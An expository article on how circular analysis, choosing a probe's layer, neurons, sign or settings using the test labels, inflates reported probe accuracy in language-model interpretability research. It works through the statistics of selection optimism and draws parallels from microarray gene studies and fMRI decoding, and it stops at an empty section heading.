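# Choosing features on the test data: does circular analysis undermine probe evidence for concepts in language models?

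## What a probe measures and where circularity enters

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from a neural network's internal activity. In work on language models, the label usually marks a concept, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a statement is true, or whether the model is about to refuse a request. If the probe predicts the label well on examples outside its training data, researchers take this as evidence that the model holds information about the concept. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count probes among the most widely used tools for this kind of analysis.

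Probe evidence depends on a reliable accuracy score. Researchers who build a probe must choose which part of the model to examine, and if they use the same data to make those choices and to measure the probe's accuracy, the reported accuracy tends to be too high. This error is called circular analysis, or "double dipping", a term that brain-imaging researchers made familiar in 2009. How much it undermines a probe result depends on where it enters the procedure.

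A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token, each layer produces a vector, a long list of numbers called activations. Each coordinate of the vector is called a neuron. Most probing studies take their vectors from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. For activations h₁ to h_d and weights w₁ to w_d, the score of an input along the direction is w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d. A linear probe adds a constant to this score and turns the result into a prediction. Researchers often prefer directions to single neurons because one neuron frequently responds to several unrelated concepts, as Barez and colleagues explain. Some also address this problem with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations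 using thousands of units, only a few of which are active at once. These units are called sparse autoencoder features.

### From labelled prompts to a reported accuracy

A small study in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) tried to decode whether a language model was about to ask for clarification. The model, Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, received 100 prompts that conflict mildly with the values models usually learn, such as a request for a message with an unkind premise. It asked for clarification on 42 prompts and nearly always answered the other 58. Five other AI models labeled the responses by vote.

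Jalal-Kamali recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, before the model began its response, at every fourth layer of the model's 80. That gives 20 vectors per prompt, each with 8,192 activations. The probe was a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability. Jalal-Kamali regularised it with a penalty on large weights, which makes a classifier less likely to fit accidents of its training examples. The penalty isn't enough here, because a probe with 8,192 weights and 100 examples can fit its training data perfectly whether or not the activations carry any signal. The probe therefore has to be scored on other examples. Jalal-Kamali used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the prompts into five groups, fits the probe on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until every group has been the test group once.

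Accuracy is the share of examples the probe labels correctly. A probe that gave every prompt the majority label would be 58% accurate on these data without having learned anything. Jalal-Kamali therefore reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, for which chance is 0.5. It was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, then stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. The abstract gives the peak, 0.87.

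Many other studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. It needs no threshold between "yes" and "no". Jalal-Kamali gives AUROC for a simpler direction, the difference between the average activations of the two classes. This direction scored 0.89 when fitted on one half of the prompts and tested on the other, and 0.96 when the halves were swapped. The 0.07 gap gives some idea of how noisy a test on 50 prompts is. A search for the best-scoring probe can end up selecting one that scored well because of such noise.

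A researcher with more data can split it into three separate parts: training data to fit the probe's weights, validation data to choose among versions of the probe, and test data to measure the chosen version once. In *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's activations reveal that a document is relevant to a search query. For their multilingual collection, they used 60% of the queries for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They chose the layer and the strength of the penalty on the validation queries.

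They also kept all documents for one query in the same part of the split, so that a probe could not benefit from what it had learned about that query in training. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) shows how such grouping can change the result. It describes a dataset of paired examples that are nearly identical but have opposite labels. A random split often put one member of a pair in training and the other in test, and held-out accuracy at layer 8 fell to 0.244, well below chance. When each pair was kept together, accuracy was 0.56.

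### Choices that can become circular

A choice is circular when the test labels influence it. The table lists the usual ones.

| Choice | Usual number of options | Circular if the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Thousands per layer | ranks neurons by how well they separate the classes, with test examples in the ranking |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Thousands or more | keeps the features that differ most between the classes, test examples included |
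| Layer | Dozens | reports the layer with the highest test score |
| Token position | A few | tries several positions and keeps the one with the best test score |
| Sign of the direction | Two | flips the direction after seeing a test score below chance |
| Regularisation strength | Around ten | keeps the penalty that gives the best test score |

Each of these choices is harmless if the researcher fixes the option in advance or picks it on training or validation data. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), for example, uses a development set (another name for validation data) to set the strength of the penalty. One version of its probe joins the activations of all layers into a single vector, so there is no layer to choose. Choices that ignore labels are also fairly safe. Keeping the neurons with the largest overall variance may be a poor idea, but it can't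 by itself produce a good test score when the labels are meaningless.

Choosing the sign of a direction on the test data can inflate a probe's score, even though the choice looks trivial. This problem arises mainly with unsupervised methods, which don't determine which end of the direction means "yes", whereas a logistic regression learns the sign from its training labels. Reversing every prediction of a two-class probe turns an accuracy of 0.244 into 0.756. A researcher who reverses the predictions whenever test accuracy falls below one half will never report a score worse than chance, and the average score on pure noise will be above chance.

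Searches over layers are often large. Barez and colleagues describe looking for the most effective layer or token position as the usual first step in work with probes. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), which studies whether models register that they are under test, searched over 480 probes, one for each combination of six training datasets and 80 layers. Neighbouring layers hold similar activations, so the 480 probes provide far fewer than 480 independent chances of scoring well by luck, but still more than one.

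One study can contain both clean and circular choices. Jalal-Kamali set the penalty by a second round of cross-validation inside each training part, so the prompts used to test a probe played no part in choosing its penalty. But the choice of layer was circular, because the headline figure of 0.87 is the highest point on a curve computed from the same 100 labels. Any layer from 36 onward would have given at least 0.83, so this choice can have added at most about four points relative to neighbouring layers on the plateau. Bernardelle and colleagues handle the same issue by reporting two figures, one for the layer picked on validation data and one for an "oracle" layer picked by test score. They state that the oracle is not a valid selection procedure and use it only as an upper bound.

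Fitting a probe's weights on the test data is a well-known mistake, and Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, call it a textbook example of overfitting. Their taxonomy of leakage, the ways information about the test data gets into a model before its evaluation, separately lists selecting features on training and test data together. This error is easier to miss because the weights are still fitted only on the training data, so the researcher can truthfully write that the probe was scored on examples it had never been fitted to. The leak happened earlier, perhaps in another script, when somebody ranked the neurons on the whole dataset.

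Using the test labels to choose a linear probe's neurons is similar to using them to fit its weights, because leaving a neuron out is the same as setting its weight to zero. A researcher who ranks 8,192 neurons using the test labels and keeps 10 has used those labels to set 8,182 weights to zero. The effect can be large. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, a study of predictions from brain connectivity, reports that selecting features on the combined training and test data raised one correlation from 0.01 to 0.48.

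### Decodable, represented, used

Researchers draw conclusions of different strengths from a good probe score. The weakest is that the concept is decodable, meaning that a given kind of classifier can predict it from the activations better than chance on new examples of the same sort. A stronger conclusion is that the model represents the concept, meaning that the model's own processing has produced a signal for it and the probe is not piecing the answer together from other information in the activations. A third is that the model uses the concept, meaning that its output would change if the signal changed.

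A concept can be decodable without being represented. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post on the method, gives the example of a camera, which hasn't learned image classification just because a network can predict labels from its photographs. Jalal-Kamali ran a related check by training the same kind of probe on the activations of a much smaller Llama model that had never produced the responses in question, and the probe scored 0.72. Much of the signal therefore seems to come from the ambiguity of the prompts themselves, which any competent model would detect. The larger model's 14-point lead is better evidence of something specific to that model, though Jalal-Kamali grants that it may partly reflect a more detailed encoding of the same prompt.

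A probe can decode information that the model does not use. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* treats this as a main limitation of the method, since a probe is trained separately from the model and its success does not show what the model does with the information. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested this in small models that learn to close nested brackets, a task where the relevant variables are known exactly. A probe's estimates of nesting depth correlated with the true depth at about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, yet removing the depth direction from the residual stream did not reduce the models' accuracy. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, while blocking a random link cut it by 0.014. The models may still use depth,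 because other interventions suggested that it helps direct that attention link. Something similar occurs in ordinary language models. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer with 0.739 accuracy on trials where the model had just given a wrong one.

Circular selection undermines the claim that the concept is decodable. If the test labels helped to choose the probe's inputs, a high score may reflect luck in the search, and there may be no signal for the model to represent or use. Claims about representation and use then lose their support too, unless the paper has evidence beyond probe scores. Jalal-Kamali has such evidence from an intervention that used a direction computed from 50 prompts. Pushing the direction from one extreme to the other raised the rate of clarifying questions on the other 50 prompts from 0% to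 86%, and removing it cut the rate from 21 in 50 to 9 in 50. These results do not depend on the probe score of 0.87. The layer for the intervention was chosen from a curve based on all 100 prompts, but this is a minor concern because the curve is so flat there.

### Control tasks, an older worry

Critics of probing have mostly worried that a probe may learn the task by itself, rather than about circularity. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this using ELMo, an early language model, and part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word one of 45 tags such as noun or adjective. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. No model could have learned these tags beforehand, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word goes with which tag. The paper defines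 selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The more flexible probe's high score on real tags is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes this test, reporting that control accuracy drops substantially on a model with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build them for properties of whole sentences.

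Memorisation and circular selection cause different problems. A probe that has memorised word identities predicts the tags of new sentences because the same words recur in them, so its score holds up on a clean test set, but the score is harder to interpret. A score inflated by circular selection falls on fresh data. A control task does not reliably expose circular selection. If a researcher picks neurons with the test labels of the real task and then runs the control on the same neurons, the search inflates accuracy only on the real task, so selectivity is also too high. Hewitt and Liang report accuracies on the development set and hand-picked some settings by their selectivity. With a handful of settings and a large corpus, this can hardly account for a gap of 20 points between probes, but it does show that their method addresses a separate concern from circular selection.

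The field's rules also reflect the older worry. Barez and colleagues close their review of probing with six methodological standards, including control-task baselines, simple probes, causal tests, and checks across random seeds and data splits. The six do not include choosing the layer or neurons without using the test data.

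## How selection turns noise into accuracy

A probe's test accuracy is an estimate of its true accuracy, the accuracy it would have on an unlimited supply of new examples. The estimate has an error that depends on which examples are in the test set. This error averages out to zero if the researcher fixed the probe in advance, but not if they picked it because it scored best on those same examples. A high score can come from a good probe or a lucky error, so picking the highest score selects for both.

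Option k has measured score sₖ = aₖ + eₖ, where aₖ is its true accuracy and eₖ its error. Suppose that all K options have the same true accuracy a. The winner is then the option with the largest error. Its reported score averages a plus the expected value of the largest of e₁, …, e_K, while its score on new data averages a. The difference is the selection optimism. Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes it for treatments in clinical trials, models on leaderboards and the most predictive features of a model. In each case, researchers use the same data to choose the winners and to measure them.

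### The largest of many errors

With n independent test examples and true accuracy p, the error in measured accuracy has standard deviation σ = √(p(1−p)/n). At 70% accuracy and 200 examples, σ is about 3.2 percentage points. The errors are close to normally distributed at this sample size, so the selection optimism is the expected maximum of K normal errors.

*Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) gives an upper bound of σ√(2 ln K) on the expected maximum error, where ln is the natural logarithm. For any positive number λ, exp(λ × expected maximum) is at most the expected value of exp(λ × maximum), because the exponential function curves upward. This expected value is at most the sum of the expected values of exp(λeₖ) over all K options, which equals K·exp(λ²σ²/2) for normal errors. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives a bound of (ln K)/λ + λσ²/2, and choosing λ to minimize it gives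 σ√(2 ln K). The proof doesn't assume that the errors are independent, so the bound also holds for options that resemble each other.

For independent errors, the bound has the right order of magnitude but is too high. In a simulation on the blog kexue.fm, the maximum of 4,096 standard normal values averaged 3.63 over 10,000 runs, while the formula gives 4.08. Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the Convergence Rate of Normal Extremes*, use a corrected centre for the distribution of the maximum, √(2 ln K) − (ln ln K + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln K)). Adding 0.577/√(2 ln K), the mean of the limiting distribution around that centre, gives a good approximation to the expected maximum when K is large. The table compares the simple formula with accurate values for search sizes that occur in probing.

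| Independent options K | Example of such a search | √(2 ln K) | Expected maximum, in units of σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Token positions | 1.67 | 1.03 |
| 32 | Layers of a mid-sized model | 2.63 | 2.07 |
| 480 | Six training sets times 80 layers | 3.51 | 3.02 |
| 4,096 | Neurons in one layer | 4.08 | 3.63 |
| 131,072 | Neurons in 32 such layers | 4.85 | 4.44 |
| 262,144 | The same neurons, with either sign allowed | 5.00 | 4.59 |

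The maximum grows slowly with the number of options. A search over 131,072 neurons has 4,096 times as many options as a search over 32 layers, but the selected option's error is only a little more than twice as large.

### A probe made of noise

Suppose a model has 32 layers of 4,096 neurons each, and no neuron carries any information about the concept. The test set has 100 positive and 100 negative prompts. We also assume that the neurons' activations are independent, which is false for real models but simplifies the arithmetic.

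For a neuron unrelated to the labels, AUROC averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of √((n₁+n₀+1)/(12n₁n₀)), where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative prompts. Here that is √(201/120,000), or 0.041. A researcher looking for the neuron most strongly related to the concept will usually accept one that is either active or silent for it. As *upper and lower tails gaussian maxima* (2017) points out, accepting either sign amounts to doubling the number of candidates. The best of 131,072 noise neurons therefore lies about 4.6 standard deviations from chance, which gives an AUROC of about 0.69. Only about one noise neuron in 200,000 does as well, so this would look like strong evidence if it were reported without the size of the search.

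The problem gets much worse when a probe combines several such neurons. Suppose a researcher has 200 training prompts and 200 test prompts, each set split evenly between the two classes. The researcher uses all 400 prompts to rank the neurons by how much their average activations differ between the classes, then keeps the top 20. The rest of the probe is built properly, from the training prompts alone. They determine whether each neuron counts for or against the concept, and the probe adds up the 20 activations with those signs and places its threshold midway between the classes.

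If each neuron's activations are scaled to have standard deviation 1, the difference between the two class averages over 400 prompts, 200 per class, has standard deviation √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1. The 20 largest differences among 131,072 neurons average about 4.0 of these standard deviations, or 0.40. When the probe adds up those 20 neurons, the gap between the class averages grows to 20 × 0.40 = 8.0, but the standard deviation of scores within each class grows only to √20 = 4.5. The threshold is then 0.90 standard deviations from each class average, which puts 82% of a normal distribution on the correct side. The probe therefore scores 82% on the test prompts, but 50% on new ones.

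With 100 neurons the average difference falls slightly to 0.36, because the researcher has to go further down the ranking. But the gap is now 36 and the spread 10, so the threshold lies 1.8 spreads from each centre. Test accuracy therefore reaches 96%, while accuracy on new prompts is still 50%.

### Why the two halves have to agree

A probe does well on the test prompts when the signs it learned in training also hold there. For an ordinary noise neuron, this happens about half the time, because its class differences in the training and test halves are independent. The difference over all 400 prompts is the average of the two, so it is large mostly for neurons whose differences happen to have the same sign in both halves. Among the selected neurons, this average is about 0.40 and the difference in each half is within about 0.10 of it, so the sign is almost always the same in both halves.

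This also explains why average test accuracy is 50% when the researcher ranks the neurons by the absolute size of the difference on the test half alone, then fits the signs on the training half. The researcher has again used the test labels to choose the neurons, and those neurons have large differences in the test half, about 0.57 on average. But the signs come from data that had no part in the selection, so about half of them are wrong.

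Choosing neurons on the test half but taking their signs from the training half is not a reliable safeguard. On pure noise, the accuracy of such a probe averages 50%, as it should, but single results vary widely. With 20 neurons, the standard deviation is about 11 points, compared with 3.5 points for a probe fixed in advance. A researcher who reverses the predictions whenever they come out below chance would report about 59% on average. If the researcher takes the signs from the test half too, accuracy is about 90%. When the neurons carry some real signal, even the average is too high, because most signs from the training half are correct and choosing the largest differences in the test half favors neurons whose test errors exaggerate the signal.

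In practice the usual mistake is the pooled version, often followed by cross-validation on the neurons that survive.

### The same mistake in gene-expression data

Cancer researchers met this problem around 2000, when new instruments let them measure thousands of genes in a few dozen tissue samples. Several groups reported that they could tell tumours from normal tissue, or one leukaemia from another, with two or three genes and almost no errors. In *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) reanalysed two of the public datasets, one with 62 colon samples and 2,000 genes per sample, and the other with 72 leukaemia samples and 7,129 genes per sample.

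They first repeated the usual procedure, choosing genes with all the samples and then estimating the error by leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests on one sample at a time. With three genes and a simple linear classifier, the error was 6.5% for the colon data and zero for the leukaemia data. When they instead used ten-fold cross-validation and chose the genes again in each fold, using only the training samples, the error was about 15% for colon and 5% for leukaemia. The earlier claims were therefore too optimistic, but the genes did carry information about the tissue.

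To remove that information, Ambroise and McLachlan shuffled the labels of the colon samples 20 times. On each shuffled set, they ran gene selection and a linear classifier called a support vector machine. Leave-one-out error averaged close to zero with 128 selected genes and about 10% with only eight. Repeating the selection inside each training part raised the error to between 40% and 45%, about what meaningless labels should give. The classes are unequal, with 40 tumours and 22 normal samples, so guessing in those proportions gives an error of 46% rather than 50%.

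They also warn that repeating the selection on part of the data will generally produce a set that shares at most a few genes with the original. A good corrected error rate is therefore evidence for the selection procedure as a whole, but much weaker evidence that these particular genes matter. The same caution applies to a list of neurons.

A standard textbook simulation shows the effect using 50 samples in two equal classes and 5,000 predictors that are pure noise. The analyst keeps the 100 predictors most correlated with the labels across all 50 samples, then gives each held-out sample the label of its nearest neighbour among the training samples. Over 50 repetitions, the cross-validated error averaged 3%, although the true error is 50%. In a random held-out group of ten samples, the selected predictors still had an average correlation of about 0.28 with the labels. When the predictors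 were selected using only the training samples, that correlation was about zero. Brain-imaging researchers later made the same point with scans simulated from Gaussian noise.

A companion simulation shows that cross-validation can cope with many more predictors than samples. It uses 500 noise predictors and 20 samples, and the analyst repeats the search for the single best predictor and its cut-off in each training part. Some predictors split all 20 samples very well, but the cross-validated error averaged about 50% across 50 datasets, as it should. The error varied a good deal between datasets, as is normal with 20 samples.

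Statisticians have disagreed about screening steps that ignore the labels. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a widely used textbook by Hastie and colleagues, allows an analyst to keep, say, the 1,000 predictors with the highest variance before cross-validation begins, because this step doesn't involve the labels. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) disputes that passage, arguing that such preprocessing can also bias the estimate. If the labels are meaningless, though, the expected accuracy stays at chance.

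### Choosing among layers

Layer selection usually involves far fewer options than neuron selection, and each option is a complete probe. Take a model with 32 layers and suppose that a probe on any of them has a true accuracy of 70%. With 200 test prompts σ is 3.2 points, and if the layers err independently, the best one exceeds its true accuracy by 2.07 × 3.2, or about 7 points. The paper would report 77% for a probe that will score 70% on new data. (The simple formula √(2 ln K) would put the gain at 8.5 points.)

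The probes' errors aren't independent, though, because neighbouring layers resemble each other and all the probes are scored on the same 200 prompts. A mislabeled or oddly phrased prompt is likely to count against many probes at once. This kind of luck raises or lowers all the scores together and gives no layer an advantage.

Selection gains less when the layers' errors are correlated. We can model layer k's error as eₖ = √ρ·c + √(1−ρ)·uₖ, where c is shared by all layers, uₖ is specific to layer k, both have standard deviation σ, and ρ is the correlation between any two layers' errors. The shared part averages zero and doesn't affect which layer scores highest, so the expected gain is √(1−ρ) times the gain for independent layers. With ρ = 0.75, the expected gain from searching 32 layers halves to 1.03σ, or about 3 points instead of 7, which is what four independent layers would give. At ρ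 = 1, all layers have the same error and the gain disappears.

On the plateau in Jalal-Kamali's curve for clarifying questions, the best and worst of the 11 layers differed by four points. If the layers were independent and had equal true accuracy, noise in a test on 100 prompts should produce a gap of 11 or 12 points. Assuming the layers were equally good, the smaller gap implies that √(1−ρ) is about 0.35 and the correlation ρ about 0.9. This is a rough estimate from one curve, but it suggests that treating each layer as an independent try can greatly overstate how much searching over layers inflates the score.

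More test data reduces the gain from selection, however correlated the layers are. With 5,000 test prompts, σ falls to 0.65 points. Choosing the best of 32 independent layers then adds 1.3 points to the accuracy, and choosing the best of four adds 0.7. An error of this size hardly matters for a claim that a concept is decodable with 70% accuracy, but it could matter for a claim that one layer or method beats another by a point.

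### Reporting the better of two signs

A researcher who reverses any direction that scores below chance is reporting the larger of accuracy and 1 − accuracy. If the true accuracy is 50%, the reported accuracy is 50% plus the absolute error. If the error is normally distributed, its absolute value averages 0.80 times its standard deviation, σ. With 200 test prompts, σ is 3.5 points, so a direction with no predictive value scores 52.8% on average. With 50 prompts, it averages 55.6%. The same rule gives an average AUROC of 0.53 in the example with 100 prompts per class.

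Choosing between two signs inflates the score more than choosing between two independent probes, which would inflate it by 0.56σ. The two signs have exactly opposite errors, so when one scores below its true accuracy by chance, the other scores above it. Compared with independent errors, positively correlated errors, like those across layers, reduce the inflation, and negatively correlated errors increase it.

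Choosing the sign as well adds little when the search is already large. On average, the best of 32 independent layers at chance scores 57.3% on 200 prompts, and allowing either sign in each layer raises this to about 58.3%. If the true accuracy is 70%, choosing the sign adds practically nothing, because the wrong sign would win only if the measured accuracy fell below 50%, which is six standard deviations lower.

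### Tuning a few settings

In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) used 13 benchmark datasets to measure the effect of choosing one or two settings, a search that machine-learning researchers had long regarded as too small to worry about. Their classifier, kernel ridge regression, can draw curved boundaries between classes. Its two settings control how finely the boundary may bend and how heavily large weights are penalized. Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of ten-fold cross-validation, one in which they tuned both settings once on all the data and one in which they tuned them again inside each training part.

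Tuning on all the data gave a lower error on every dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.19 points. The largest difference was on a breast cancer dataset with 277 cases, where the error was 26.3% instead of 27.5%. The smallest was on an artificial dataset with 7,400 examples. These differences are much smaller than the 47 points in the textbook simulation, but Cawley and Talbot note that competing classifiers often differ by no more than this. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) cites their paper as the reason for not choosing a probe's layer by its test score.

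The paper also shows that a noisy search can lead to a worse classifier as well as an exaggerated estimate of its accuracy. Cawley and Talbot drew 1,000 small samples from an artificial problem for which they could compute a classifier's true error, and used an optimiser to adjust the classifier's settings step by step to reduce the cross-validated error. The cross-validated error fell throughout, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the optimiser had begun fitting chance patterns in the sample.

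Adding more settings to tune made this worse. A more flexible version of the classifier gives each input feature its own scale, so tuning can effectively switch features off. On a heart disease dataset with 13 features, this version had a better selection score than the simple version (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but a higher error on test data (22.8% against 16.7%). The simple version is a special case of the flexible one, so with perfect tuning the flexible version would have been at least as accurate.

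The inflation also doesn't reliably cancel out when a study compares two methods. Cawley and Talbot examined a common shortcut in which researchers tune the settings on the first five of 100 random splits and use the median values for all 100. On the heart data, this lowered the apparent error of kernel ridge regression by 1.01 points and that of a Gaussian process classifier by 0.27. Part of the improvement came from taking the median, which smooths out badly tuned values, and part came from testing on examples already used for tuning. Kernel ridge regression, whose tuning was noisier, gained more. A comparison between two kinds of probe has the same weakness if the researcher reports the best of 80 layers for one and a single fixed layer for the other.

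### What governs the size of the inflation

When only the best-scoring option is selected, the size of the test set affects the inflation more than the number of options does. Going from 200 to 800 test prompts halves σ and therefore halves the inflation. To get the same reduction by searching less, a researcher with 131,072 independent neurons would have to discard all but about 50 of them before looking at the labels. Correlation between errors also reduces the inflation, because it can make the effective number of options far smaller than the actual number.

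This reassuring arithmetic doesn't apply to probes that combine many selected features. There are more than 10³⁵⁰ ways to choose 100 neurons out of 131,072, and the small advantages of the chosen neurons add up. In the noise example, raising both halves from 200 to 5,000 prompts cuts the average class difference of the top 100 neurons from 0.36 to 0.07, but the probe still scores 64% on the test half without any signal. A large test set therefore gives poor protection against a careless choice of features, though it protects fairly well against a careless choice of layer.

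Selection produces less optimism when the true effect is strong, for two reasons. First, a clearly better option is usually chosen because it is better, rather than because of noise. If one of the 32 layers has a true accuracy of 80% and the rest have 70%, the search on 200 prompts usually finds the better layer, and the optimism falls from about 7 points to about 2, even with independent errors. Second, σ shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. At a true accuracy of 95% in every layer, the best of 32 independent layers gains about 3 points, compared with 7 when there is no signal. Ambroise and McLachlan found a similar pattern in gene data, with a smaller bias for the two leukaemias, which are easy to tell apart, than for the colon samples.

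## Brain imaging: voxels chosen with the test runs included

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Every two or three seconds the scanner produces an image, typically made up of around 100,000 small cubes called voxels, each a few millimetres across. In a decoding study, researchers train a classifier to tell from the pattern of activity across voxels what a volunteer was looking at or doing. This is the same design as a probing study, with voxels in place of neurons. Researchers usually restrict the classifier to a region of interest, which they can define by anatomy or by picking the voxels that responded differently to the things they want to tell apart. Picking voxels by their responses is circular if those responses include the test data.

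### Two findings above 90%

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) demonstrated the error on real brain scans. Volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers asked whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects, reveals the object's category and which judgment the volunteer was making.

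They first chose voxels using data from all the runs, where a run is one uninterrupted stretch of scanning. They compared every pair of conditions, each condition being one task combined with one category of object, and kept any voxel whose response differed between two conditions at p < 0.001. Chance alone produces such a difference in one comparison out of 1,000, but every pair gave each voxel another chance to qualify.

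They split the data only after choosing the voxels, using odd-numbered runs for training and even-numbered runs for testing. Within each half, they averaged the activity pattern for each condition. To classify a test pattern, they compared it with the training patterns for two conditions and chose the one it correlated with more strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

Accuracy was above 90% for both category and task. The researchers then replaced the scans with random numbers from a Gaussian distribution, repeated the analysis and got equivalent results. Voxels had passed the selection because their noise happened to differ between conditions in the same way in the odd and even runs. The 20-neuron noise probe in the previous section reached 82% for the same reason.

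When the researchers chose the voxels without the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance. Accuracy for the category fell to about 75% but remained significant, in agreement with an earlier study.

Both circular scores were above 90%, so readers could not tell from them which finding was real. Subtracting the same amount from both scores would not have corrected the error. Category decoding lost roughly 15 points, but taking 15 points off the task score would have left it at about 75% too, when the correct figure was 50%. The only way to tell which finding was real was to rerun the analysis with voxels chosen without the test runs.

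### A real region with a false difference

Selection can also distort findings about a region that really responds. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain of 18,000 voxels and an experiment with four conditions, A to D. A block of 100 voxels in the middle was equally active in A and B, and inactive in C and D. They added noise, smoothed the images slightly and searched for voxels that were more active in A than in D. They kept only clusters large enough that noise alone would produce such a cluster in at most 5% of experiments. The search correctly located the active block, apart from some voxels at the edges.

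They then averaged the activity of the voxels they had found and used the same data to test whether the region was more active in A than in B. The true difference was zero, so a sound test at p < 0.05 should give a significant result in about 5 of 100 simulations. Their test gave 20. At p < 0.01 it gave 9, when a sound test would give about one. The bias came from voxels at the edges of the region. A voxel there was more likely to pass the search if noise had raised its signal in A, but noise in B did not affect whether it passed.

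A probing study could make the same mistake. Suppose a researcher picks neurons that separate false statements about geography from true ones, then uses the same prompts to show that these neurons respond more strongly to false statements about geography than to those about history. The neurons may well track falsehood, but the evidence that they specialise in geography is biased, because the researcher selected them partly on chance variation in their responses to the false geography prompts.

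A selection rule can bias a later test even when the two look unrelated. Kriegeskorte and colleagues describe choosing voxels by the sum of their responses to A and B, then testing the difference between A and B. This is usually safe with equal amounts of data for both conditions. But if there are 150 trials of A and 50 of B, the average for B has three times the error variance of the average for A. Voxels with a large sum then tend to be ones where noise raised the B average more than the A average, so the measured difference A − B comes out too low. Choosing neurons because they are active in both classes causes the same problem when the classes differ in size.

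The distortion in this simulation was moderate because the selected voxels had to form a connected block, which limited how closely the selection could fit the noise. Kriegeskorte and colleagues expect larger distortions when the selected voxels can be scattered anywhere, as in the decoding example, and when there are more voxels to choose from.

### How common the error was

Kriegeskorte and colleagues read all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%). Another 20 (14%) described their methods too briefly to tell whether they had one.

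They counted a paper if it contained even one circular analysis, whether or not its main claim depended on it, and they could not measure how large the distortions were, so they did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong. Their impression, which they did not quantify, was that the worst forms were also the rarest. They knew of no paper in their field that had tested a classifier on its own training data. Choosing voxels using all the data before separating training from test data, as in their decoding example, was more common. Reporting a region's average response on the same data used to define the region was very widespread but usually distorted results less.

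They also call circularity "the error that beautifies results", and suggest that the practice lasted because selection makes results look more consistent with the hypothesis behind the selection, which helps a paper get published.

### Correlations with personality

A more public argument in 2009 concerned studies that linked brain activity to personality and emotion. In one of them, 13 volunteers experienced social rejection in a game, and the distress they reported correlated at 0.88 with activity in one brain region. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) argued in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* that many such correlations were too high to be believed. The paper first circulated as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience".

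Their argument starts from reliability, the correlation between repeated measurements of the same people. Noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them, so that

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2).

Vul and colleagues estimated that personality questionnaires rarely have a reliability above 0.8, and fMRI measurements rarely above 0.7. Even if brain activity and personality were perfectly related, the expected correlation would therefore be at most √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75 (they give 0.74). Published correlations often exceeded this.

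Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 papers how they had obtained their correlations, and 53 replied. In 28 of these papers, researchers had correlated every voxel with the personality measure, kept the voxels with the highest correlations, and reported the correlation for those voxels on the same data. To show the effect of this selection, Vul and colleagues simulated experiments with 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels of noise. Keeping the voxels that passed p < 0.01 gave correlations of around 0.8 and convincing scatterplots.

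They also explain that circular analysis can create a false contrast between two groups. A study of jealousy had reported that activity in one region correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, while activity in a different region correlated at 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. The researchers had picked the first region for its correlation in men and the second for its correlation in women, so selection inflated only the two high figures. Random data could produce the same apparent sex difference. A probing paper that picks neurons on one model or language and then reports that they fail on another is open to the same objection.

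### What the critics disputed

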